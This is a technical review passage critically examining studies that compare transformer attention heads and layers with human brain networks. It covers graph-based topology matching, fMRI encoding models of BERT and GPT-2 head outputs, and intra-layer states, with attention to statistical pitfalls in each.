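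The idea comes from an earlier paper with some of the same authors, *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that tokens are independent of one another and exchange information only through their positions. The paper lists this as a limitation, because the exchange in a real vision transformer often depends on the image's content.

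The assumption suits some heads much better than others. If a head always attends to the previous token, its position-only graph captures most of what it does. But induction heads and the BERT head that links verbs with their direct objects attend to positions that depend on the text. For heads like these, the graph captures only whatever positional preference they have regardless of content.

The assumption also becomes less accurate with depth. The models that supply a $P$ of this kind add it once, at the start, and 11 layers have changed the embedding by the time it reaches a head in layer 12. The formula still gives that head the same bare position vectors as a layer-1 head. Some positional information probably survives in the residual stream, but the formula does not measure how much. The study reports most matches with higher-order networks in the deep layers, where the approximation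 is weakest.

A depth trend in these graphs therefore describes how the learned query and key matrices differ between layers when they all receive the same artificial input. It does not show how information moves through the model.

Two further steps remove the direction of attention. The formula has no term for the mask that stops GPT-2 from drawing on later tokens. Chen and colleagues also average each link with its reverse, because their five measures apply to undirected graphs. The resulting graph no longer shows whether patch A draws on patch B or B draws on A. Resting correlations have no direction, so removing direction from attention makes the two kinds of graph more comparable, but it also discards a basic feature of attention.

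*Transformer Connectomics* matches a head to a cortical region and the whole model to the brain, while here a head corresponds to an entire brain network and an image patch to a region. The functional links in *Transformer Connectomics* are also closer to functional connectivity in the brain, because they come from activity on real text, whereas a graph built only from positions has no activity to correlate.

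A match with the visual network means that a head's links between positions have similar summary statistics to the links between regions of that network. It does not mean that the head processes visual information, since a head in a language model can match the visual network without ever receiving an image.

### Five measures and a similarity score

Chen and colleagues rescale the non-zero links in each head's graph so that the weakest is close to 0 and the strongest close to 1, then calculate five measures of the graph.

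| Measure | Definition | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Average clustering coefficient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2T_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$ | The neighbours of a node are also linked to each other |
| Modularity | $\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(W_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$ | The graph divides into groups with stronger links inside them than chance would give |
| Degree standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k_i-k_{\text{avg}})^2}$ | A few hubs have much stronger connections than other nodes |
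| Average shortest path length | $\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d(i,j)$ | Nodes are far apart |
| Global efficiency | $\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d(i,j)}$ | Nodes are close together |

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of nodes, $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$ (how connected it is), $T_i$ is the number of triangles around it, and $m$ is the sum of all link weights. $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ belong to the same group and 0 otherwise.

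The distance $d(i,j)$ is the length of the shortest route between nodes $i$ and $j$, where each link has a length of 1 minus its weight. Suppose the link between A and C has a weight of 0.1, the link between A and B has a weight of 0.9, and the link between B and C has a weight of 0.8. The direct route from A to C has a length of 0.9, but the route through B has a length of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so $d(A,C) = 0.3$.

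The rescaling could exaggerate small differences in heads whose attention depends little on position. If a head spread its attention almost evenly over 197 tokens, every weight would be about 0.0051. Rescaling would stretch tiny deviations, say from 0.0050 to 0.0052, over the full range from 0 to 1, so they would look like strong preferences in the five measures.

The five values form a profile for each graph. Chen and colleagues standardise the measures, so that they are on a common scale, and then calculate the cosine similarity between a head's profile $v_m$ and a brain network's profile $v_b$:

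$$s=\frac{v_b\cdot v_m}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_m\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two profiles point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. These invented profiles show how it works:

| | Clustering | Modularity | Degree spread | Path length | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Visual network | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
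| Default mode network | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For the head and the visual network, the dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The lengths of the two profiles are $\sqrt{7}$ and 2, so the similarity is 5 / (2.65 × 2), or about 0.94. For the head and the default mode network, the dot product is 4 and both lengths are $\sqrt{7}$, so the similarity is 4/7, or about 0.57. The first version of the study uses a threshold of 0.8 for a match, so this head would match the visual network but not the default mode network.

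Cosine similarity does not depend on a profile's magnitude, so doubling all five of the head's values would leave both similarities unchanged. A head can therefore match a network even if the head's graph is far more clustered and has far more dominant hubs.

With only five measures, a threshold of 0.8 is less strict than it sounds. If profiles pointed in random directions in five dimensions, about 2.8% of pairs would exceed it. Each head is compared with seven networks, so its chance of matching at least one could be close to 20%. Path length and efficiency also capture nearly the same property, since path length averages the distances between nodes and efficiency averages the inverses of those distances. With four independent measures, the chance for a single pair rises to about 5%. Real profiles do not point in random directions, so these figures cannot estimate the study's actual error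 rate, but they show why a match needs a comparison with other graphs.

### Graph size as a source of matches

The number of nodes can change all of these measures. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) shows that two graphs with the same layout can have different values because one has more nodes or more links. For example, in a ring where every node is linked to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the average path length.

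According to van Wijk and colleagues, weighted links do not solve the problem, because networks also differ in link strength. A common remedy is to divide each measure by its value in a random graph of the same size. This can make the bias worse for the clustering coefficient, because size affects random and orderly graphs differently. None of the methods they examined allowed a fully unbiased comparison.

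Chen and colleagues' study divides 136 brain regions among seven networks, an average of about 19 per network, while a typical vision head has 197 nodes. The networks also differ greatly in size. *State and Trait Anxiety Share Common Network Topological Mechanisms of Human Brain* lists the number of points on the cortical surface in each of the seven networks, excluding very small patches. The somatomotor network has 3,202 points and the default mode network 2,784, but the limbic network has only 300. That study divides the cortex differently, so its counts only roughly indicate the networks' relative sizes in Chen and colleagues' study.

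All the heads in a vision transformer have graphs of the same size, so graph size alone could not make matches change from layer to layer. But it could affect which network a head is matched to. This matters most for the limbic network, which is small and lies where the fMRI signal is poor.

### The order of matches across layers

Chen and colleagues report that the dominant matches shift from the limbic and visual networks in shallow layers to the dorsal attention, ventral attention and default mode networks in deeper ones, and they relate this shift to the principal gradient. Their evidence is a supplementary figure with bar charts for four vision transformers that differ in size but were trained the same way. The main text includes no statistic for the trend, such as a correlation between a head's layer and the position of its matched network on the gradient.

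The limbic matches fit the gradient poorly because they come first, before the visual ones. Chen and colleagues call this the only exception and suggest that early heads, like the limbic system, use coarse impressions to establish context. In their example, the blurred outlines of raindrops bring umbrellas or wet streets to mind. But the graphs contain no picture, so they cannot show that early heads respond to coarse impressions. The limbic network also covers a wide range of the gradient, so the gradient does not clearly predict where the limbic matches should appear.

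The somatomotor network is a clearer exception. It lies at the sensory end of the gradient, but in ViT-base, a 12-layer vision transformer, its matches increase in layers 9 and 10, after the visual matches have declined. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads may provide a second stage of spatial perception. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the idea that transformer layers and brain networks share the same order, and a late peak for a sensory network would normally count as evidence against that idea.

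Few attention heads also match the networks toward the far end of the gradient, the default mode and frontoparietal networks, and matches with the frontoparietal network appear only in the larger models. In the deep layers, most matches are with the two attention networks, which lie between the ends of the gradient. With depth, matches therefore shift mainly from sensory networks to intermediate ones.

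Without the limbic, somatomotor and frontoparietal networks, the order is visual, dorsal attention, ventral attention and default mode. The visual network comes first and the default mode network last, as the gradient predicts. A random ordering of four networks would do this one time in twelve. Four models show the same trend, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they share an architecture and a training recipe, so they are not independent confirmations.

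A steady change with depth also has a simpler explanation. Chen, Du and colleagues found in 2022 that the clustering coefficient of position-only graphs tends to rise in deeper layers. If one of the five measures rises steadily with depth, the heads' profiles shift steadily too, and the brain networks closest to them change. The matched networks would then follow some order even if the rise had nothing to do with abstraction.

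Chen, Du and colleagues interpreted the rise in clustering as low-level features combining into high-level ones. But MetaFormer, one of the models in that comparison, averages each patch with its neighbours in a fixed window. Its graph contains no learned weights, so any rise in its clustering must come from the architecture.

### Models without the trend

The trend does not extend to all vision transformers. At the 0.8 threshold, DINOv2 and MAE match none of the seven networks. MAE learns by reconstructing missing image patches, and Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps its attention on local texture. This explanation fits DINOv2 less well, because its training favours the meaning of an image over its pixels. The revised abstract describes DINOv2's low alignment compared with its predecessors as a "non-intuitive" finding.

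Yet Dorszewski and colleagues found a progression from colours to objects in DINOv2, though it was less regular than in other models. A model can therefore become more abstract with depth even if none of its heads matches a brain network by this method. This is a serious limitation of the graph measures if abstraction is the best candidate for an order that transformers and the cortex share.

DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, has fewer matches than ordinary vision transformers of similar size. In the small and base versions, nearly all matches are with the visual and limbic networks, so there can be little progression from one brain network to another across layers. The share of matched heads also falls as the models get larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate the convolutional network more closely and so inherit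 its bias toward local detail. This decline did not occur in every model family, and some became more brain-like with size.

Base models and their instruction-tuned or chat versions had almost the same distribution of matches across layers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining determines how a model is organised. However, their graphs would not show changes in how heads respond to content, which instruction tuning might be expected to produce.

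### Random graphs and the test of order

In a 2022 paper, Chen, Du and colleagues used two graph measures, clustering and path length, to compare artificial networks with animal brain networks. They found that vision transformers were close to the brain networks of rats, cats and macaques, while convolutional networks were closer to those of worms. They suggested that this might reflect the superiority of transformers. But the values for convolutional networks came from an earlier study in which the nodes were channels, not positions, so the two kinds of model may differ partly because the researchers built their graphs differently. Because similar graph statistics are easy to find, the claim also needs a comparison with random graphs to show whether attention heads resemble brain networks more than arbitrary graphs do.

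If attention heads resemble brain networks more than random graphs do, that is evidence of similarity but not of a match in order. Suppose every head in a model had a similarity of 0.9 to some brain network, while random graphs reached 0.3. Rearranging the layers would not change this result, because the random graphs contain no information about depth. To test for an order match, researchers need to keep the heads' graphs fixed and shuffle either the layer numbers or the names of the brain networks. If the real arrangement follows the gradient much better than the shuffled ones, similarity alone cannot explain the match.

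Models with random weights are another useful baseline because they separate the effects of training from those of architecture. *Transformer Connectomics* scores its 26-head circuit partly on purity, the proportion of heads that fall into the main group for their role. The trained model scored 0.81–0.85, while a model with random weights scored 0.70. The paper also reports an average purity of about 0.66 when the roles were shuffled among the heads 10,000 times. Without these baselines, readers would probably greatly overestimate how much training contributes to the score.

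### One axis of overall similarity

Every head has seven similarity scores, one for each brain network. Chen and colleagues treat these scores as coordinates in a seven-dimensional space and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which heads vary most. Two components account for 96% of the variance. The heads form a continuous arc when plotted on these two components.

The first component seems to track a head's overall similarity to all seven networks, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a gradual overall increase in brain-likeness. A head at the high end would resemble both the visual and default mode networks, while a head at the low end would resemble neither. On a sensory-to-higher-order axis, heads should instead become less similar to the visual network as they become more similar to the default mode network.

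This pattern arises when the seven networks have similar values on the measures that differ most between heads. The best-matching network may then depend on a small difference in scores. With a threshold of 0.8, a head that scores 0.81 for the visual network and 0.79 for the default mode network counts as a visual match only. A small shift in these scores in a deeper layer could reverse the labels, even if the head had hardly changed.

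The arc may partly result from how the scores are calculated. All seven scores derive from five measures, so they have at most five independent dimensions. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of each profile, which places every head on the surface of a sphere. If heads vary mainly in two dimensions, they lie close to a circle on that sphere. Converting to seven scores turns the circle into an ellipse, and part of an ellipse looks like an arc. The same shape could appear even if the seven reference graphs had nothing to do with the brain.

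The arc separates groups of models, and some of the differences between them are informative. According to the revised abstract, models that learn global meaning align with higher-order networks, while those that learn local detail align with sensory networks. But this comparison between models provides little evidence about the order of layers within any one of them.

### Borrowed position vectors

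Most of the language models in the study use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the dot product of a query and a key reflects the distance between their tokens. These models have no table of position vectors that could serve as $P$.

Chen and colleagues therefore borrowed position vectors from other models: 50 from GPT-2 for language and 197 from ViT-base for vision. They stretched or shrank each vector by linear interpolation to fit the new model. A GPT-2 vector with 768 numbers, for instance, would need 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also multiplied the vectors by

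$$k=\frac{(\sigma_Q+\sigma_K)/2}{\sigma_P}$$

where $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the query matrix, the key matrix and the borrowed vectors. This prevents a large difference in scale from dominating the result.

Embeddings with the same width and scale can still differ in what their numbers represent. The order of the numbers in an embedding is largely arbitrary, so a value halfway between two neighbours has no natural interpretation. Llama's query and key matrices were also trained on Llama's own embeddings, in which the 200th number has no particular relation to the 200th number in GPT-2's. The formula leaves out the rotation, which these models use to represent position. Stable results across different donors or scales would show that these choices matter little, but not that the graphs describe how a rotary model uses position.

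One of the main findings on language models is that eight families that use rotary encoding, including LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, occupy almost the same part of the arc. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar pretraining. But the borrowed vectors could also explain it, because all eight graphs use the same GPT-2 vectors and GPT-2 itself has a similar distribution.

The same problem affects the multimodal models. In the vision components of CLIP and BLIP, which have their own learned position vectors, 32.6–46.5% of the heads match a brain network, compared with 100% in the vision components of models with rotary encoding. Chen and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding gives images and text a common geometry and allows a deeper fusion of the two. However, the models with rotary encoding also use borrowed position vectors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect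 of rotary encoding. The language components of CLIP and BLIP also reach 100% with their own vectors. With or without borrowed vectors, a threshold that every head passes does little to distinguish between heads.

Vision transformers with their own position vectors therefore give the most relevant results on whether the order of layers matches the order of brain networks. Their graphs at least combine matrices and positions from the same model.

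### Brain-likeness and accuracy

The first version also tests whether more brain-like models perform better. It defines a model's brain-likeness score as the sum of all its heads' positions on the first component. Among 30 vision models, this score was not significantly correlated with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test (correlation = 0.266, p = 0.156).

With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.266 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.57, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The score also adds up heads instead of averaging them. If two models have heads with the same average position on the component, the one with more heads gets a score further from zero. The correlation therefore mixes brain-likeness with model size, which has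 its own relation to accuracy.

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that the positive trend gave "empirical support" to the idea that brain-like organisation contributes to performance, although they added that brain-likeness and accuracy are not "identical twins". The revised abstract reports only that there was no significant correlation.

The first version places models in a "Brain-like Space" and describes the emergence of brain-like cognitive functions, though it warns that such scores can mislead without rigorous controls. The revision also renames this space a "topological alignment space" and refers to alignment scores. The narrower terms suit the evidence better, since topology here means the five summary measures of a graph. A claim about cognitive functions would need information about what a head computes from a particular picture or sentence, which these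 measures don't contain.

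## Predicting brain activity from individual attention heads

An encoding model can show whether a head and a brain region respond alike to the same sentence, which Chen and colleagues' graphs cannot. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to attention heads in 2024. Using fMRI scans recorded while 63 people listened to spoken stories, they predicted activity in 1,000 brain parcels from the outputs of BERT's 144 heads. Eighteen listeners heard two stories, and the other 45 heard a third.

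The strongest result concerns look-back distance, or how far back in the story a head draws its information. Heads that look back a few words better predict activity in some brain regions, and heads that look back much further better predict it in others. The evidence that deeper layers match higher-order brain networks is weaker, and it differs between embeddings and head outputs.

### Why heads can be separated and embeddings cannot

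Each of the 12 heads in a BERT layer outputs 64 numbers, and joining them in head order gives a list of 768. A regression gives each number its own weights, so researchers can keep only one head's weights and see how well that head predicts activity in a parcel.

An embedding is as long as the heads' outputs joined together, but every head can change every number in it, and the embedding holds only the total. If a number rises by 5, head 1 may have added 5, or it may have added 8 while head 2 subtracted 3. The feed-forward network makes the heads even harder to separate, because what it adds depends on their total. Embeddings also accumulate across layers, so those from different layers are much alike, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that head outputs are largely uncorrelated from one layer to the next.

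Head outputs, combined across all layers and heads, predicted brain activity about as well as embeddings did in ten regions. These ranged from Heschl's gyrus, the site of early auditory cortex, to the posterior medial cortex, a high-level association area. In nine of the ten, both did better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. Neither predicted activity in early visual cortex, as expected when people are only listening.

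### Preferred layers of embeddings and head outputs

Kumar and colleagues then fitted each layer separately. For embeddings, brain scores in most regions rose fairly steadily with depth and peaked in the late-intermediate or final layers, regardless of where the region was in the cortex. The researchers concluded that the embeddings do not map cleanly onto a cortical hierarchy for language.

The results were different for head outputs. The regression used all 12 heads of a layer together, so it again had 768 numbers per layer.

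| | Embeddings | Head outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean preferred layer in language parcels | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Average size of score changes between neighbouring layers | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Layers where they add most to the other's predictions | Later | Earlier |
| Pattern across the cortex | Most parcels prefer the final layers | Preferred layer increases along a cortical hierarchy |

The difference arises because embeddings accumulate information from earlier layers. If early-layer information predicts a region's activity, the layer 12 embedding can still contain that information, but that layer's head outputs probably don't.

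Only the head outputs support the claim that BERT's layers follow the cortical hierarchy, and summaries of the study can easily miss this by merging the two results. The difference between 7.2 and 8.9 is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it does not show an order, since the mean would be about the same if every parcel preferred layer 7. The evidence for an order is a map of preferred layers on the cortex, limited to parcels where both kinds of vector reached at least 20% of the noise ceiling. Kumar and colleagues do not report a correlation between preferred layer and a region's rank alongside the map.

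fMRI results with embeddings have continued to challenge the idea that transformer layers and the cortical hierarchy share an order, as the title of *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) suggests.

### A map of 144 heads

To compare individual heads, Kumar and colleagues fitted one encoding model to the outputs of all the heads at once. For each parcel, they measured the overall size of the weights on a head's 64 numbers:

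$$g_{h,p}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{64} w_{h,k,p}^{2}}$$

Here $w_{h,k,p}$ is the weight that parcel $p$ gives to number $k$ from head $h$, averaged over listeners and stories. This produced a table of 144 heads by 192 parcels in language-related regions. They summarised the table with principal component analysis, which places heads that contribute to similar parcels close together on a map.

The map shows how a joint model distributes weight among heads, so a large $g_{h,p}$ is not quite the same as a high brain score. If two heads had identical outputs, ridge regression would split the weight between them, and each would look half as important as it would alone.

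The first two components account for 92% of the variance, but the ninth correlates most strongly with layer number (r = 0.45), followed by the fifth (0.40) and the first (0.26). The first nine components together account for 95%, only three percentage points more than the first two, so the ninth can account for little more than half a percent. The correlation of 0.45 therefore does not show that depth organises 92% of the variance.

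On each of the first two components, heads from BERT's intermediate layers tend to lie at the negative end, while heads from early and late layers lie together at the positive end. A simple correlation with layer number can miss this kind of relation. If a head's position depended only on its squared distance from the middle of the model, the correlation would be zero, even though depth determined the position completely.

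If layer order matched the cortical hierarchy, early layers would lie at one end of the first component and late layers at the other. Kumar and colleagues interpret the positive end, which includes posterior temporal cortex, as a preference for earlier layers. That preference would fit a region close to auditory cortex, but late layers also lie at the positive end.

The bend may come from BERT itself. In a separate analysis, Kumar and colleagues compared the layers by which moments of a story produced similar head outputs. The early layers resembled certain late layers more than certain intermediate ones. If early and late heads carry similar information about the story, a brain region that favours one group will probably favour the other too.

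### The shuffling control

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether heads matter as units. They shuffled the fitted weights among the heads of each layer, creating 12 artificial heads per layer that each mixed weights from real ones. They then rebuilt the map.

| | Real heads | Shuffled heads |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first two components | 92% | 17% |
| Highest correlation with layer | 0.45 | 0.25 |
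| Highest correlation with look-back distance | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The fall from 92% to 17% is strong evidence that the grouping into heads matters. Numbers from the same head contribute to similar parcels, while random sets of numbers from the same layer do not.

The shuffled correlations of about 0.25 may be due to chance. With 144 heads, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the highest correlation among a hundred or more components would often be close to 0.25. The original correlation of 0.45 with layer is well above that, so some relation to depth is probably real, even if it involves little of the variance.

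The shuffle moved weights only within layers, so each layer kept its own set of weights. If the relation to depth came from differences between whole layers, much of it should have remained. Instead it weakened, which suggests that a layer is too coarse a unit. This fits the finding that heads within a layer have very different functions. But the control does not directly test the order of the layers, because it never shuffles the layer numbers.

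### Look-back distance

To measure look-back distance, Kumar and colleagues gave BERT the 128 tokens that preceded the end of each scan, about 30 seconds of speech. If $S$ is the set of $n$ tokens spoken during the scan and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$, the distance for one head is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j<i}A_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

averaged over all scans. Suppose a head gives "plan" a weight of 0.5 on a token two positions back and 0.1 on a token 40 positions back. The first adds 1 to the distance and the second adds 4, so one faint link to a distant word can outweigh a strong link to a near one. For a quarter of BERT's heads, the distance exceeded 30 tokens, which is about seven seconds of speech.

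Look-back distance correlates with the second component at 0.65. Prefrontal and left anterior temporal parcels are more strongly associated with heads that have long look-back distances, while temporal parcels, mostly on the right, are more strongly associated with heads that have short ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal and left anterior temporal parcels may integrate more context. The regression did not include any of the heads' properties, so the encoding model could not have produced the gradient by using look-back distance directly.

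This is better evidence that the model and the brain share an organisation by span of context than by depth. A head in any layer can look far back, and span and depth correlate most strongly with different components. The evidence also fits reasonably well with Blank and Fedorenko's failure to find different windows within the language network, because the 192 parcels include auditory cortex and medial regions outside that network. But the left anterior temporal parcels are inside it, so this does not fully reconcile the two studies.

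Another possible explanation is that a head predicts a region's activity because both change slowly, even if the two do not combine words in a similar way. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would have a look-back distance of about 64 tokens without retrieving anything in particular. Its output would be a running average of the story, and so would change slowly. Kumar and colleagues found that head outputs as a whole change more slowly than embeddings. Comparing heads with equally slow outputs but different look-back distances would help separate the two explanations.

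The 128-token input also limits look-back distance, so no head could draw on a whole 38-second paragraph, the scale associated with the default mode network. Context can accumulate over several layers, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so a head with a short look-back distance may still pass on information from much earlier in the story.

They repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which also has 144 heads. Look-back distance again had the stronger correlation, this time with the first component (0.77), while layer correlated with the third (0.60). The look-back gradient appears in two models with different training and different rules about which words a head can use. Layer is more clearly related to the map in GPT-2 than in BERT, but on a lower-ranked component than look-back distance.

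### Heads that track grammar

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether the heads that carry information about a grammatical relation are the ones that predict activity in particular brain regions. For each head, they trained a classifier to detect a relation, such as that between a verb and its direct object, during each scan. They then correlated classifier accuracy with brain score across all 144 heads.

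The angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus showed fairly high correlations for many grammatical relations. In posterior temporal cortex, the correlation was clear for direct objects and for clauses that complete a verb, as in "she said *that he left*". The two medial prefrontal regions showed almost no correlation, although head outputs predicted their activity too. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these regions and the heads share information beyond grammar, about meaning or wider context. Broca's area, the frontal region traditionally linked to syntax, had only a weak association with specialised heads.

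The correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled numbers among heads and when they replaced BERT with an untrained copy, so the architecture and the stories alone cannot explain them. GPT-2 gave higher correlations but smaller differences between regions. These results concern what heads do rather than which layer they are in. Kumar and colleagues also found no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and cortical areas.

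A good brain score is also a poor indicator of how much a model relies on a head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing brain-like heads does much less damage than removing heads chosen for their causal effect.

### Thirteen states inside each layer

A head's output is one of several vectors that a layer computes. *The Mind's Transformer* (Chen and Sivakumar, 2026) compared 13 of these vectors in 21 language models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-oss families, with sizes from 270 million to 123 billion parameters. The brain data came from 49 English speakers who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*.

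Two of the 13 states are the embedding that enters the layer (usually called the hidden state) and its normalised version. Seven belong to the attention step: queries and keys (each before and after rotary position encoding), values, headwise transformations, and the combined output of the heads. The last four run from the embedding after attention to the output of the feed-forward network. The winning state for each voxel is the one with the highest brain score.

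In auditory cortex, rotated queries best predicted activity in 74% of the voxels, compared with 8% for queries before rotation. Feed-forward states best predicted activity in much of the language network, especially the state after the vector is first expanded. Chen and Sivakumar describe this as a hierarchy within each layer, in which early attention states match sensory cortex and later feed-forward states match association cortex.

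They also report that the best predictor is a state other than the usual hidden state or the headwise transformations in over 90% of voxels in the language network and 96% in auditory cortex. These figures overstate the problem for earlier studies, because if all 13 states were equally good, one of the 11 less-studied states would come out best 85% of the time by chance. Choosing the best state for each voxel raised the average correlation only from 0.433 to 0.450 in the language network, but more substantially in auditory cortex, from 0.407 to 0.475.

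Studies that used only hidden states therefore probably lost little accuracy in language regions but underestimated how well language models can predict auditory cortex. Their conclusions about which layer best predicts each region are less secure, because the best layer may differ between hidden states and queries, just as Kumar and colleagues found that it differed between embeddings and head outputs.

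A hierarchy within each layer is a separate claim from a match between layer order and the cortical hierarchy. Every layer repeats the same steps, so a query in layer 30 comes after the feed-forward output of layer 29. If processing order determined the match, that query should resemble higher-order cortex more than a feed-forward state from layer 1 does. Grouping states by their place within a layer shows which kind of operation best matches a region's activity, regardless of the layer's depth.

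The evidence for a smooth progression is also thin. To measure it, Chen and Sivakumar ranked eight of the 13 states and calculated the average rank of the winners in each region. They started the ranking with queries because queries were the first to align consistently with sensory cortex, so part of the expected result is built into the scale. Average rank rose across four regions, from Heschl's gyrus to the middle temporal gyrus, with an $R^2$ of 0.74–0.79 in the five model families. With only four points, unrelated values would produce a fit this good 11–14% of the time. Agreement between the families is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five predict the same brain data.

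Beyond the middle temporal gyrus, the trend levels off across the language network, as expected if language regions do not form a sequence of their own. Queries before rotation, the earliest state in the ranking, were still the best predictor for 19% of the voxels in that network, so the division between attention and feed-forward states is far from complete.

### Rotary encoding and auditory cortex

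Auditory cortex responds to sound, but all 21 models receive only text. Chen and Sivakumar nevertheless call the result for rotated queries the first neurobiological validation of rotary encoding. A simpler explanation may be that rotation adds information about a token's position to its query.

The angle of rotation depends on a token's position, so even if every word had the same query, the rotated queries would rise and fall in regular waves over the text, some fast and some slow. A regression could combine these waves to follow the pace of the speech or slow changes in the listener's response. It would then predict activity in auditory cortex even if the model processed language nothing like the brain does.

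Chen and Sivakumar checked part of this by subtracting the score of random embeddings, which reflect when words occur but not what they mean. The gain in Heschl's gyrus, measured for a model that combines the best numbers from all 13 states, was still 29%. But ordinary random embeddings do not contain the waves, so random vectors rotated by the same angles as the queries would make a stricter baseline.

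Two later studies suggest that which states best predict brain activity depends on the situation. Yamashita and Nishimoto (2026), in *Transformer intermediate states reveal representational divergence between conversational production and comprehension*, used the same 13 states from one layer of GPT-NeoX to predict the brain activity of eight Japanese speakers in conversation. For listening, the combined attention output was most often the best predictor with one second of context, a feed-forward state with four seconds, and headwise transformations with eight. For speaking, keys and queries were most often the best predictors. But the leading states predicted best in only 11–16% of voxels, not far above the 8% expected if all 13 were equal.

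In *Inside the Multilingual Transformer*, Uyar compared people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, French and Chinese, and found no support for the planned hypothesis that semantic regions favour feed-forward states. This is weak evidence against the original finding because the analysis is self-published, used two different models, and isolated information shared across languages. Still, it makes calling the hierarchy universal look premature.

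### Attention weights

Some studies use a head's attention weights instead of its output. The weights do not show what a head retrieves, since two heads could attend to the same word and take different information from it.

Lamarre, Chen and Deniz used the attention weights of BERT and GPT-2 to predict the brain activity of six people reading narratives. The weights predicted activity better than non-contextual word vectors in much of the frontal and temporal cortex, and better than contextual embeddings in some places. The middle layers gave the best predictions.

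Larger models produce a closer fit. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 50 people who read five science articles in a scanner with eye tracking. The researchers used attention weights to predict brain activity and regressive saccades, the backward jumps readers make to earlier words. These jumps make up 15–25% of eye movements in reading and may reflect the brain's use of earlier words to work out the current meaning, according to Nastase (2025) in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*.

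Fit to both brain activity and eye movements improved from GPT-2 to the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. In the eye-movement analysis, each head supplied one predictor for the regression, so the smallest GPT-2 had 12 predictors per layer and the largest LLaMA had 64. Some of the improvement could come from the extra predictors. Nastase notes that other studies still found an effect of model size after reducing all models to the same number of dimensions.

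Instruction tuning made no difference to the fit. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' graph comparison, in which base and tuned models had almost the same matches, but Gao and colleagues used real text and could better explain why. On plain sentences, attention in most of the tuned models barely differed from attention in their base models. It changed clearly when an instruction, such as a request to translate, came before the sentence, but the people in the scanner received no such instructions.

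Gao and colleagues compared models by their best-performing layers, which does not show whether different brain regions are best predicted by layers at different depths. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) examined every head but pooled voxels from several language regions, so it does not show this either. In models that predict the next word, high scores were concentrated in subsets of heads and did not change smoothly with depth, although whole-layer scores rose towards the output.

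Parra also found that attention weights mattered only marginally, in contrast to Lamarre and colleagues. The stimuli may explain the disagreement. Parra's six participants read separate sentences averaging 13 words, while Lamarre and colleagues used continuous narratives. A head that normally attends 30 tokens back cannot do so in a 13-word sentence, so single sentences are a poor test of look-back distance, the property that best organises Kumar and colleagues' map.

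## Layer-by-layer prediction of fMRI responses to language

Most studies that compare language models with the brain use whole layers instead of single heads, usually by fitting an encoding model to each layer's embeddings. Their most consistent finding is that a model's middle layers predict fMRI responses better than its first or last ones. The evidence that brain regions differ in which layers predict them best is much weaker. The most direct test of this claim, with listeners in three languages, found no common order.

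### Early studies and what they meant by hierarchy

This research began with an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformer, reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, recorded people's brain activity as they listened to podcasts and predicted it from a three-layer LSTM. The LSTM's vectors predicted activity better than static word vectors, which stay the same wherever a word appears. Jain and Huth also varied the number of preceding words the network received to map how sensitive each part of the cortex was to context. Auditory cortex depended on context less, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain-inspired AI inspires insights about the brain (and vice versa)*. In this work, a region's level in the hierarchy depended on how much context helped to predict its activity, regardless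 of layer depth.

Toneva and Wehbe added transformers, including BERT, to the comparison in 2019, varying both the layer and the length of the context. Later papers cite them for two findings, neither of which ranks brain regions: intermediate layers predict brain activity well, and about 10 to 20 words of context give better results than longer windows.

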